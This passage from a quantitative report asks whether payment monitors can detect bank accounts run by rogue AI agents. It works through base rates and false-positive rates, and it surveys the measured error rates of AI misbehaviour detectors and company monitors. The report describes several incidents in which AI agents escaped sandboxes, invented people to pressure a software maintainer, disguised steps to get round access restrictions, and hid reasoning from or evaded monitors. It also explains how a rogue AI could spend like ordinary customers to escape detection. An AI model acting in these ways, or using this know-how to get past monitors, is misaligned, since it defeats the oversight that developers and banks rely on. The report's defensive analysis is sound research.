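The known paying population on x402 is therefore between about 17,000 wallets active in a month and 720,000 over nine months. The running example assumes a much larger population, which is more realistic for a future in which agents routinely use cards than for the end of 2026. A smaller population would help the monitor only if the number of rogue accounts did not shrink in proportion. With ten rogue accounts among 720,000 wallets, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would raise about seven false alerts and eight true ones.

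### Accounts, transactions, operators or models

The number of false alerts depends on what the monitor scores and how often, as well as on how many agents there are. The next table is based on the same 10 million accounts and an assumed 10 billion transactions a year, or 1,000 per account.

| What the monitor scores | Scores per year | False-positive rate | False alerts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
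| Each account, once | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| Each account, every day | 3.65 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 36,500 |
| Each transaction | 10 billion | 1 in a million | 10,000 |
| Each transaction | 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 |

A supplier could quote a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for three of these four detectors, though their yearly false alerts differ by a factor of a thousand. With daily scoring, limiting false alerts to 100 a year would require a rate of about 1 in 36.5 million per account per day.

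If each day's false alerts fall on accounts at random, at a daily rate f, the chance that a given legitimate account sets off at least one in a year is 1 − (1 − f)^365. For a daily rate of 1 in 100,000, that is 0.36%, or about 1 in 275. In practice, false alerts probably recur on the same accounts. If an account looked odd on Monday because a business uses it to rent computers in bursts, it will probably look odd again on Tuesday. In the extreme case, the same 100 accounts set off every false alert all year. An investigator who clears each account and then mutes it has 100 cases to look at instead of 36,500, but could miss a rogue AI that later takes over a muted account.

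Daily scoring also gives the detector more chances to catch a rogue account. If it has a 1% chance of catching one each day, and the days are independent, it has a 97% chance of doing so within a year. But at least one alert over a year is weaker evidence than an alert on a single day. On a single day, a rogue account is 1,000 times as likely as a legitimate one to set off an alert (1% against 1 in 100,000). Over a year, it is only about 270 times as likely to set off at least one (97% against 0.36%), because recall can't go above 100% while false alerts keep accumulating.

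Scoring by transaction can make a detector look much better than it is. Suppose the ten rogue accounts are as busy as the others, so they make 10,000 of the ten billion transactions. A detector that flags 80% of these, with a false-positive rate of one in a million, raises 8,000 true alerts and 10,000 false ones. Its precision by transaction is 44%. But the true alerts all concern the same ten accounts, while the false ones are scattered over nearly 10,000 legitimate accounts, so its precision by account is 0.1%. An investigator could start with the accounts that have hundreds of alerts each, which works well unless some legitimate accounts behave unusually enough to get hundreds too.

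Some operators would set off repeated false alerts, because transactions are spread very unevenly. In Ling and colleagues' data, a single operator, lnpay, had 337 wallets that made 31.6 million payments. At one false alert per million transactions, it would set off about 32.

A monitor could score operators, the people or companies behind groups of accounts, instead of individual accounts. Ling and colleagues grouped wallets that had received their money from the same source or whose addresses shared a pattern unlikely to arise by chance. The 112 busiest paying wallets made half of all x402 payments on Base, but once wallets were grouped by operator, just three operators accounted for half. Grouping lets a monitor combine weak signs from several accounts, and there are fewer operators than accounts to score. If the 10 million accounts belonged to one million operators, and a different operator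 ran each of the ten rogue accounts, the base rate would rise tenfold to 1 in 100,000. If a single rogue AI ran all ten, the base rate would stay at one in a million.

The grouping can also combine unrelated customers into one operator, because companies that host wallets for other people's agents often fund them all from one treasury. A rogue AI with a hosted wallet would then be hidden in its host's group.

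The broadest unit to score is the underlying model. A few developers' models presumably run most agents, so the list to score is short. Learning that one model misbehaves more than others would raise the odds that each account it runs is rogue, but it would not show which ten accounts among millions are. An x402 payment record also doesn't identify the model. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes that an agent's identity should link its operator, model version, authority over a wallet and permitted tasks, which would at least make it possible to compare models.

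Copies of a model share its faults, so rogue accounts may come in batches. An average of ten a year could mean roughly ten every year, or a 1% chance each year of 1,000 and a 99% chance of none. The average base rate is one in a million either way, but in the second case every alert is false in 99 years out of 100.

### What is known about rogue behaviour

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR found that agents inside four AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments. This finding is about what the agents could do, and METR did not try to count how often they had done it. Any of the four companies could also have left the exercise without explanation before agreeing to what METR would publish about it.

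*Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a likely motive for taking extra computing power. Developers train models to finish tasks within a limit on computing power, so an agent may take more just to complete its assignment. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular model through an account, but the account had no credit left, so it searched online for a free model and used that instead. An agent that behaved like this with a company card would be overreaching rather than rogue, like the OpenAI model that spent from the crypto wallet.

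METR also placed a researcher, David Rein, inside Anthropic for three weeks to work out how a hostile Claude might escape notice. Rein estimated that if it repeatedly took rogue actions, the company would catch it within days, or at most weeks. The time to detection matters because the base rate depends on how many rogue accounts are open at once. If 100 rogue AIs a year each opened an account and kept it for five weeks, about ten would be open on any given day. If each kept its account for three days, there would usually be one or none. Rein's estimate applies to a company's internal network, and nobody has a similar estimate for a bank.

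A rogue AI that covers its own costs would also have to earn money. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four attempts. This is mild evidence against self-supporting rogue accounts in the spring of 2026, but weaker evidence against them today, because Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5.

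In September, Mills (2026) reported a much larger number in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps an outside evaluator would consider problematic, including escaping from sandboxes (closed test environments), hijacking websites and trying to get round monitors. Some happened in the real world and others in internal tests, including tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Mills's sources were anonymous, and most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

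Dividing these incidents by the number of test runs, which the same sources put at hundreds of thousands or more, would not give a meaningful rate, because some incidents didn't come from tests and the investigators were still adding to the total. Published test rates also transfer badly to real accounts. Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in a test where it could not complete the task any other way. Applying that rate to 10 million accounts would give 150,000 rogue ones, which is implausible.

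The most precise count comes from the *Incident Report* of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran seven models a total of 122 times in a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer who had to approve it, but a human reviewer refused.

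Ten in 122 is 8%, but the results varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, over 43 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models had no incidents in their combined 44 runs. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used. AISI had allowed open internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the problem within the rules. AISI cautions that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

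The invented identities are still relevant to payments, because one way a rogue AI might get a payment account is to open it under a false name. But the agents' accounts were on a code-sharing site, which is presumably much easier to join than a bank, and the agents were trying to solve the problem AISI had set.

Estimating a base rate from this evidence requires the probability that an agent adopts a goal of its own, then escapes its operator's control, obtains a payment account, and keeps the account until the monitor checks it. The incidents are mostly evidence of a weaker version of the first step, in which an agent breaks rules to finish a task. There is little evidence on the other steps, and multiplying guesses for them could produce almost any estimate.

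More testing of the same kind would not soon show how rare rogue accounts are. If an event never occurs in n independent trials, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If a company ran 300,000 realistic tests and never saw a rogue agent acquire an account, the limit would be 1 in 100,000, which still allows 100 rogue accounts among 10 million. Lowering the limit to 1 in a million would take three million tests without a single case, all close enough to real use for the result to apply there.

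### Fraudsters and hijacked agents in the same search

Criminals would also misuse some agent accounts. Suppose that 10,000 of the 10 million accounts belong to fraudsters or to agents that criminals have hijacked, and 10 belong to rogue AI. If a detector flags 80% of each group and no legitimate accounts, it raises 8,008 alerts, of which 8, or about one in 1,000, are for rogue AI.

This detector never flags an honest customer, but in a search for rogue AI its false-positive rate is 0.08%, because it flags 8,000 of the 9,999,990 accounts that rogue AI does not run. An alert is excellent evidence that something is wrong with an account. But the detector is equally likely to flag a fraudster and a rogue AI, so an alert leaves the odds of rogue AI to fraud unchanged at 1 to 1,000. To bring those odds to even, an investigator needs 30 decibans of evidence that distinguishes rogue AI from ordinary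 crime, which a detector that better separated bad accounts from honest ones would not provide.

The 8,000 other finds are false alarms only in the search for rogue AI, and they could be enough to justify the system to a bank's fraud department. For an AI developer or a regulator, they are time-consuming false alarms, because each is a real crime that somebody has to investigate before ruling out rogue AI. A monitor that serves both groups should report one precision for any wrongdoing, which is 100% in this example, and another for rogue AI, which is 0.1%.

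Handling all the alerts as fraud still has some value in the search for rogue AI, because freezing a rogue AI's account cuts off its money even if the bank suspects only fraud. But the bank would have no reason to tell the model's developer, so other copies could keep operating elsewhere. If the bank then trained its next detector on its closed cases, the rogue account would be labeled "fraud" in the training data.

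The figure of 10,000 bad accounts is also an assumption, and the x402 data suggest that accounts which merely look bad may be far more common. Ling and colleagues trained a classifier on human judgements of which payers looked artificial, and it flagged 88% of the 457,400 payers they could not link to any group. They warn that the classifier may reflect the annotators' stereotypes, because honest agents also pay automatically, at regular intervals and in identical tiny amounts. Hodge adds that, under the limits a bank would set for human customers, agents' payments would be too small to trigger nearly any limit on value but numerous enough to exceed nearly every limit on number.

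Normal behaviour is also changing quickly. According to Grigera Naón, the typical new wallet in late 2025 held its first deposit for 73 days before paying for anything. By the third quarter of 2026, the median wait was 18 minutes, and about two-thirds of new wallets were spending within an hour. A detector trained in 2025 to treat such quick spending as suspicious would flag most new wallets a year later.

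### Precision at three base rates

Nobody can determine the base rate, so the table gives the precision for three base rates spanning a factor of 10,000, with recall held at 80%. Among 10 million accounts, these rates correspond to 1,000, 10, and an average of 0.1 rogue accounts.

| False-positive rate | 1 in ten thousand rogue | 1 in a million rogue | 1 in a hundred million rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
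| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% | 0.08% | 0.0008% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 89% | 7.4% | 0.08% |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 44% | 0.8% |
| 1 in ten million | 99.9% | 89% | 7.4% |

A detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 could therefore be anywhere from very good to nearly useless, depending on what share of accounts are rogue, which nobody knows. About nine in ten of its alerts would be true if one account in ten thousand were rogue, but only about one in 1,250 would be true if one account in a hundred million were.

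At the lowest base rate, about nine in ten searches would have no rogue accounts to find. Even with a false-positive rate of one in ten million, the monitor would raise an average of one false alert per search and one true alert about every twelve or thirteen searches.

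## What error rates detectors of AI misbehaviour reach

Nobody has payment records from accounts known to belong to rogue AI, so nobody can measure how many such accounts a payment monitor would catch. The nearest evidence comes from detectors that examine an AI system's tool calls, commands, written output and sometimes its reasoning. Most published false-positive rates for these detectors lie between 1% and 30%. In the running example, the false-positive rate has to be about 8 in ten million for half of the alerts to be true.

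### Hijacked agents

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* covers agents hijacked through prompt injection. It first audits eleven published evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Six evaluations did not test on data from a second source, and only one included an attacker who adapts to the detector.

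They then tested their own detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions. One detector, which had the ROC area of 0.879 mentioned earlier, combines counts of the tools an agent called with ten features of the session, such as its length. The researchers set its threshold to catch 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data. On the test data, it caught 77.1% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19.2% of legitimate ones. If 86% of sessions were attacks, as in the most extreme evaluation in the audit, 96% of its alerts would be true. That share would fall to 43% if 16% of sessions were attacks, and to 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one, if 2% were.

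These error rates imply a likelihood ratio of about 4. In the running example, a detector with the same rates would flag about 8 rogue accounts and 1.92 million legitimate ones, so about one alert in 250,000 would point to a rogue account. However, the rates were measured on sessions rather than accounts, and no bank would use a threshold that flags a fifth of its customers. A stricter threshold might do better, but the test had only 825 legitimate sessions, too few to measure a false-positive rate far below 1%.

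The 7.6% precision also depends on which legitimate sessions were in the test. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions but 38.7% of the hard negatives, which made up 27% of the legitimate test sessions. Precision at a 2% attack rate would have been 11.7% if all the legitimate sessions had been ordinary and 3.9% if all had been hard negatives. A developer could therefore make the same detector look up to three times as precise by testing it on easier legitimate sessions.

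Hard negatives matter even more when the false-positive rate is very low. Suppose a payment monitor covers 10 million accounts, including 10,000 whose owners legitimately rent computers in sudden bursts. If it flags 1% of these bursty accounts and one in a million ordinary accounts, the bursty accounts produce 100 false alerts and the ordinary ones produce about 10. If the monitor also catches 8 rogue accounts, its precision is about 7%. A test without the bursty accounts would have given a precision of about 44%.

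Two of the detectors did very well on AgentDrift. One of them, which reads all the text in a session, caught 76% of the attacks and flagged none of the 825 legitimate sessions. But it had mostly learned patterns that came from how the data were made. The software that generated the sessions used a different template for each category, so the token "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary sessions and in under 5% of hijacked ones.

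The researchers then tested the detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real models. Every detector trained on AgentDrift performed at about chance level there, with ROC areas between 0.47 and 0.52. When the text-reading detector was trained on AgentDojo instead, it reached 0.996, largely by recognising a few fixed phrases in the benchmark's attacks. Developers of a payment monitor would face the same risk, since they would have to train it on simulated rogue accounts. The monitor could learn patterns specific to the simulator and then do very well in any test that used the same simulator.

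False-positive rates also rose when agents used unfamiliar tools. When the researchers hid every tool's name, the combined detector's rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%, and the rate for a detector that reads the order of tool calls rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Hiding some names during training largely fixed this for the second detector, whose rate then stayed between 5% and 7%. New sellers and payment methods might similarly raise a payment monitor's false-positive rate unless its developers prepared for them.

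One detector, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did transfer. It uses a language model to check whether an agent's latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. It needed no training on either benchmark and reached a ROC area of 0.93 on AgentDojo, but its error rates were less stable. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the language model, it flagged 3.8% of legitimate runs in AgentDojo and 31.3% in AgentDrift. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 32% in AgentDojo and 5% in AgentDrift.

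### Language models as judges

AlignmentCheck is a judge, a language model that assesses another model's behaviour. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested judges on coding agents. They generated pairs of runs from a catalogue of 127 incident patterns. In one run of each pair, the agent does the task faithfully. In the other, it departs from the task at a known step, for example by leaking data or mining cryptocurrency. They call the second kind rogue, which is a broader definition than the one used here because the agent need not have escaped anyone's control.

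GPT-4.1-mini, the study's preferred judge, caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the clean ones. Its reported precision of 60% assumes that 8.1% of runs are rogue. At a base rate of one in a million, the same error rates would make about one in 59,000 alerts true.

Felicia and colleagues also tried OpenAI's o4-mini, which had a recall of 88% and a false-positive rate of 0.9%. Those rates would improve the figure to about one in 10,000. However, the main test had only 108 clean runs. If o4-mini was evaluated on the same runs, its 0.9% rate reflects a single false alarm, which is compatible with a true rate between about 0.02% and 5%.

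Recall means little without the false-positive rate. Another detector in the same test, a set of 847 pattern-matching rules, caught 86% of the rogue runs but also flagged 78% of the clean ones, so an alert multiplies the odds that a run is rogue by only 1.1. On average, the rules raised the alarm five steps before the agent did anything wrong.

AI judges do worse when they aren't told which kind of misbehaviour to look for. For *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) generated 4,000 chatbot replies, half of them containing one of ten kinds of covert manipulation, such as hidden advertising or emotional pressure. When they told GPT-4.1 which kind to look for, it missed 12% of the manipulative replies and flagged 10% of the clean ones. When they asked only whether a reply was manipulative in any way, those rates rose to 20% and 19%. A search for rogue AI in payment data is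 closer to the open-ended task, because nobody knows what rogue spending looks like.

Srivastav and colleagues also calculated how precision falls as manipulation becomes rarer. In one kind of manipulation, a chatbot is needlessly cautious. When half of the replies were manipulative in this way, GPT-4.1 caught 99% of the manipulative ones, and 82% of its alerts were correct. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 22%, so precision would be about 19% if 5% of replies were manipulative, and about 0.5% if one in 1,000 were.

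In the open-ended test, the newer GPT-5.4 flagged only 10% of clean replies, about half as many as GPT-4.1, but it missed 27% of the manipulative ones. The reasoning model o3 flagged only 3% of clean replies but missed 52% of the manipulative ones, while Claude Opus 4 missed 2% of the manipulative replies but flagged 66% of the clean ones. All of these models are now old, and current ones may be better judges. But the test was unusually easy, since each reply was a single message and any manipulation in it was obvious.

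Naagarajan and Streif's *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a monitor that needs neither examples of misbehaviour nor a description of it, unlike all the detectors so far. It is meant to catch runs in which an agent fails at its task without an error message, often by giving up early. The monitor records the model's internal activity during successful runs and flags a new run if its activity is too far from that. The operator sets the false-positive rate directly by choosing what share of successful runs the monitor may flag.

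Naagarajan and Streif chose a false-positive rate of 10%. At that rate, precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% failed. These figures imply a recall of about 63%. They concluded that such a monitor should rank runs for people to review, not replace the review. The developers of a payment monitor would start from a similar position, with plenty of legitimate accounts and no known rogue ones, so they could set the false-positive rate in the same way but would not know the recall.

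The next table applies each detector's error rates to a base rate of one in a million.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | True alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked sessions, combined detector | 77% | 19% | 4 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Failed runs, internal activity | 63% | 10% | 6 | 1 in 160,000 |
| Manipulative replies, GPT-5.4, open-ended | 73% | 10% | 7 | 1 in 140,000 |
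| Manipulative replies, o3, open-ended | 48% | 3% | 16 | 1 in 63,000 |
| Rogue coding runs, GPT-4.1-mini | 95% | 5.6% | 17 | 1 in 59,000 |
| Hijacked runs in AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck | 88% | 3.8% | 23 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Rogue coding runs, o4-mini | 88% | 0.9% | 98 | 1 in 10,000 |

An alert from the best of these detectors supplies about 20 decibans of evidence, but a monitor needs 60 to reach even odds. Most of the tests were small or artificial, but the shortfall is so large that even if o4-mini's true false-positive rate were a tenth of the measured rate, only about one alert in 1,000 would be correct.

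### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in their own logs

AI companies that monitor their own agents report far lower alert rates. By March, OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of sessions by its internal coding agents over five months, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). The monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end and rated the severity of anything suspicious. About 1,000 sessions triggered a moderate alert, many of them because staff were provoking misbehaviour as a test. No session outside these tests triggered the highest level, meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

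If "tens of millions" means 20 to 90 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert in one session out of every 20,000 to 90,000. Even if all of the roughly 1,000 alerts were false, its false-positive rate at that level couldn't be much higher than this. At the same rate, the running example would produce about 110 to 500 false alerts. If the monitor also caught 8 of the 10 rogue accounts, 2% to 7% of its alerts would be true.

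That recall is an assumption. OpenAI acknowledged that it can't yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour its monitor misses in real use. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but employees presumably notice the more obvious cases.

At the highest severity level, the false-positive rate is probably below 1 in 6 million, because at least 20 million sessions produced no alert. That would be low enough for the running example. But a monitor that never raised an alert would have the same record, so the figure is useful only alongside evidence of recall.

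These rates are also per session. At one false alert per 20,000 sessions, an account with 1,000 sessions a year would have about a 5% chance of at least one false alert. If all 10 million accounts had that many sessions, the monitor would wrongly flag nearly half a million of them in a year.

OpenAI's monitor had much more information than a bank would, because it could read the user's request, the model's reasoning, every command and every result. In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways round it, disguising what it was doing, before it switched to an approach that respected the restriction. Anyone who reads the request and the reasoning can see that the user didn't ask the agent to get round the restriction. A bank would see a payment record, which shows an amount, a time and a seller. If an agent rents a server, the record may look the same whether or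 not the user wanted one. A bank does know some things that a transcript leaves out, such as who funded an account, but it would still have to guess what the agent was told to do.

Even full transcripts can mislead a monitor. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In the most worrying incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor treated them as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

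Mythos 5 also tried to use logins for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. When this failed, it found a free way to continue. A payment monitor would have recorded a failed payment at most.

To check for other cases, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. The 1.9% isn't a false-positive rate for misbehaviour, because the first pass wasn't looking for misbehaviour.

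The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one transcript in 70 million. AI companies can therefore search their own logs for events much rarer than the rogue accounts in the running example, if they can afford to have a model read millions of transcripts. The share of incidents that such a search misses is harder to determine, because finding all four known incidents is compatible with a recall as low as 47%. Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked a batch that contained the fourth incident.

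Legitimate cybersecurity exercises are hard negatives for the classifiers Anthropic uses to stop customers from hacking with its models. These classifiers flagged more than 40% of the models' turns in each of the three incidents on which Anthropic tested them. But Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity exercises, because they would flag so much of the legitimate work.

The number of alerts may depend on how much time staff have to review them, as well as on the detector. ai.rud.is (2026), a personal blog, summarises an August risk report from Anthropic that describes a filter which leaves about 50 sessions a week for researchers to read. OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts in five months average about 46 a week. The similarity may be a coincidence, but a company that can read 50 cases a week has a reason to set its threshold to produce about that many.

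OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to customers. Its *Safety overview* (September 2026) states that a similar system covers all tool use by its model GPT-6 Astra outside the company, but does not give the number of alerts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitor used inside the company pages people who can stop the work.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better alignment, and its other tests support this. But it also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When told to evade the company's monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to lower recall, and it isn't possible to tell how much from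 the flag count alone.

### How to measure a very low error rate

The rule of three, the 3/n limit used earlier for tests in which no agent goes rogue, also applies to false alarms. If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance that n clean accounts raise no false alarm is (1 − f)^n, which is close to e^(−nf) when f is small. This chance is 5% when nf equals ln 20, or about 3. A developer therefore needs about 3 million clean accounts without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a million.

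The test needs many more accounts if it produces false alarms or if the target is stricter. With one false alarm, it needs about 4.7 million accounts to support the same limit, and with two it needs 6.3 million. For nine in ten alerts to be correct, a monitor needs a false-positive rate of about 9 in 100 million. Showing that would take about 34 million clean accounts without a false alarm, over three times the number in the running example.

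The published tests are much smaller than this. The text-reading detector that flagged none of the 825 legitimate AgentDrift sessions could still have a false-positive rate of up to 0.4%, which would produce 40,000 false alerts among 10 million accounts. In a test with 108 clean runs, a detector that flagged none of them could still have a rate of up to 2.8%.

The 3 million accounts must also be free of rogue AI. At a base rate of one in a million, three of them would be rogue on average, and a detector with 80% recall would flag an average of 2.4. Even if it never raised a false alarm, it would have only about a 9% chance of finishing the test without an alert. Somebody would therefore have to investigate every alert well enough to tell a rogue AI from a fraudster or an unusual customer. A good detector would appear to have failed if investigators mistakenly cleared a rogue account, and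 a bad one could appear to have passed if they judged an honest account to be rogue.

The rule also assumes that the accounts are independent. If a company runs ten accounts in exactly the same way, a detector will probably flag all of them or none. Three million accounts belonging to 300,000 such companies might amount to only 300,000 independent tests, which would raise the limit to 1 in 100,000. The result also applies only while legitimate behaviour stays the same, and the legitimate behaviour of new crypto wallets changed greatly within a year.

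Finally, the developer has to fix the threshold before the test, because anyone could otherwise get a perfect result by setting it just above the highest score of any clean account. Naagarajan and Streif avoided this by never scoring a successful run against a reference that included that run. But their main test had only 64 successful runs, so they could not have set a false-positive rate much below 2%, let alone one in a million.

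Measuring recall takes a much smaller test. If a detector catches 80 out of 100 simulated rogue accounts, its recall on accounts like those is probably between 71% and 87%. That is precise enough for most purposes, but real rogue accounts may differ from the simulated ones.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained to work alone for long periods misbehaved in internal use in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. In one case, the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox so that it could post its results on a public website. OpenAI paused access, built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones had, and missed only minor cases. But OpenAI designed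 them after seeing these failures, so the replay is a weak guide to how well they would catch new ones. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious, and has since been adjusting it to reduce needless interruptions.

Recall can fall sharply when the target influences the evidence. In the study of hijacked agents, altering one session feature that an attacker controls reduced the combined detector's recall from 77% to 3%.

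### Rogue accounts that behave like ordinary customers

Similar behaviour by rogue and legitimate accounts puts a mathematical limit on how accurately any detector can tell them apart. The invented figures below divide accounts into three spending patterns.

| Spending pattern | Share of legitimate accounts | Share of rogue accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Steady small purchases | 90% | 50% |
| Bursts of rented computing power | 9% | 30% |
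| Anything else | 1% | 20% |

A monitor that has only the pattern to go on must choose which patterns to flag. Flagging everything except steady small purchases gives a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 10%, a difference of 40 percentage points. No other choice gives a larger difference. Flagging only "anything else" gives a recall of 20% and a false-positive rate of 1%, a difference of 19 points.

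The largest difference that any choice can give is called the total variation distance between the two kinds of behaviour. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap, and here it is 0.4. For every detector that uses the same data, therefore:

recall − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

This follows from the definition. A detector flags some set of possible records. Its recall is the probability that a rogue account's record is in that set, and its false-positive rate is the same probability for a legitimate account. A detector that makes some of its decisions at random does no better, because its recall and false-positive rate are averages over several such sets.

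In a search for ten accounts, the false-positive rate has to be practically zero, so recall can't be higher than the distance. The 80% recall in the running example therefore requires a distance of at least about 0.8. Nobody knows whether the real distance is close to that.

Most alerts can also be false when the distance is large. In the table, flagging only "anything else" gives the highest likelihood ratio, 20. With one rogue account in a million, only about one alert in 50,000 would be true, even though the distance is 0.4. For half of the alerts to be true, the monitor would have to find patterns a million times as common among rogue accounts as among legitimate ones.

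If a rogue AI spent its money exactly as ordinary customers do, the distance would be zero. Recall could then be no higher than the false-positive rate, and an alert would be no evidence that an account was rogue. At a distance of 0.01 and a false-positive rate near zero, a monitor would catch at most one rogue account in 100, so if there were ten, it would most likely catch none. A more powerful model or a longer training run can't raise this limit, because it applies to every detector that reads the same records.

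Watching for longer helps only if there are small differences to accumulate. If an account's payments are independent, the distance between two histories of n payments is at most n times the distance between single payments. With a distance of 0.0001 per payment, the distance over a year of 1,000 payments is at most 0.1.

Different data can raise the limit, which helps explain why transcripts are so useful. If a transcript includes everything in the payment record, any rule for flagging payments can also be applied to transcripts. The distance between rogue and legitimate transcripts is therefore at least as large as the distance between their payments, and probably much larger.

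Behaving like an ordinary customer would also limit a rogue AI. If it needed far more computing power than legitimate accounts buy, it would have to stand out or do without, so a monitor might restrain it even without catching it. This restraint is weaker when legitimate spending varies more. If many legitimate agents suddenly rent large numbers of servers, a rogue AI could rent more without looking unusual.

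## How many bank alerts lead to a report or a conviction

Banks have searched payments for signs of money laundering for decades, so their results are the closest thing to a track record for payment monitoring. Money laundering means moving the proceeds of crime so that they seem lawful. A US bank that suspects money laundering must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Investigators from hundreds of agencies can search these reports. In the best-known survey of US banks, about one alert in 25 led to a SAR, and about one alert in 600 led an investigator to ask the bank for more information.

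### From an alert to a report

Most alerts begin with a simple rule. US banks must report cash transactions over $10,000, so some criminals split a large sum into several smaller deposits, which is called structuring. To catch this, a bank might flag every deposit between $9,500 and $9,999. In an example from *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post by Furst on a software vendor's blog, this rule flags ten transactions, and only one is suspicious. The rule checks only the amount, so it can't separate the suspicious transaction from the other nine.

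FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) describes what usually happens after an alert. Staff review it and close it if it is plainly a false alarm. Otherwise they gather more information and open a case. A more senior reviewer or a committee then decides whether to report it, and the bank either files a SAR or records why it did not. The bank must file if the transactions total at least $5,000 and it either suspects a crime or can find no reasonable explanation for them, so a SAR does not establish that anyone committed a crime.

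The most widely used figures for these steps come from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large US banks by their lobbying group. In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs, or about four for every 100 alerts. Thirteen of the banks also estimated the share of their cases that led to a SAR, which averaged 42%. If that average held for all 19, they opened about 1.5 million cases, or roughly one for every ten alerts, and closed most alerts after the first review.

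The true share of alerts that led to a SAR was probably below 4%. FinCEN noted that the survey counted only money-laundering alerts but included SARs about fraud. Some SARs start with an employee who notices something odd, not with software. If suspicious activity continues, the bank files again every 90 days, and these repeat filings made up about 15% of all SARs in 2019. But one SAR can cover several alerts, so more than 4% of alerts may have contributed to a report.

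The ratio also depends on the type of banking. In late 2017, the consultancy EY (2018) surveyed banks, most of which reported on their European operations.

| Type of banking | Closed at first review | Ended in a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 76% | 14% |
| Corporate | 69% | 6% |
| Wealth management | 85% | 1% |
| Markets | 85% | 0.2% |

In the markets sector, which trades securities and currencies, banks commonly went a whole year without any alert leading to a SAR. A monitor's success in one business is therefore a poor guide to its success in another, including a new one such as payments by AI agents.

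Later evidence is weaker because it consists of practitioners' estimates rather than counts. In *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, Redhead (2021) drew on 63 interviews held during 2020 with people from banking, regulation, law enforcement and related fields. Interviewees most often estimated that 2% to 10% of alerts lead to a report, though two compliance professionals had seen 20% to 30%. The 2% to 10% range is close to the 2017 figures, and Redhead concluded that it had hardly changed in decades.

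### Where "90 to 95% false" comes from

People who sell or study monitoring software often repeat that 90% to 95% of alerts are false. Furst credits the figure to an unnamed report by the accounting firm PwC. This is probably *From Source to Surveillance*, a September 2010 PwC paper that Redhead lists among the sources for industry estimates. If so, the figure describes software from 16 years ago.

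Other firms have since given similar figures. McKinsey's *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime* (2020) puts the share of false alerts above 90% at most banks, in a footnote that cites no data. Redhead gives a range of about 70% to 95%.

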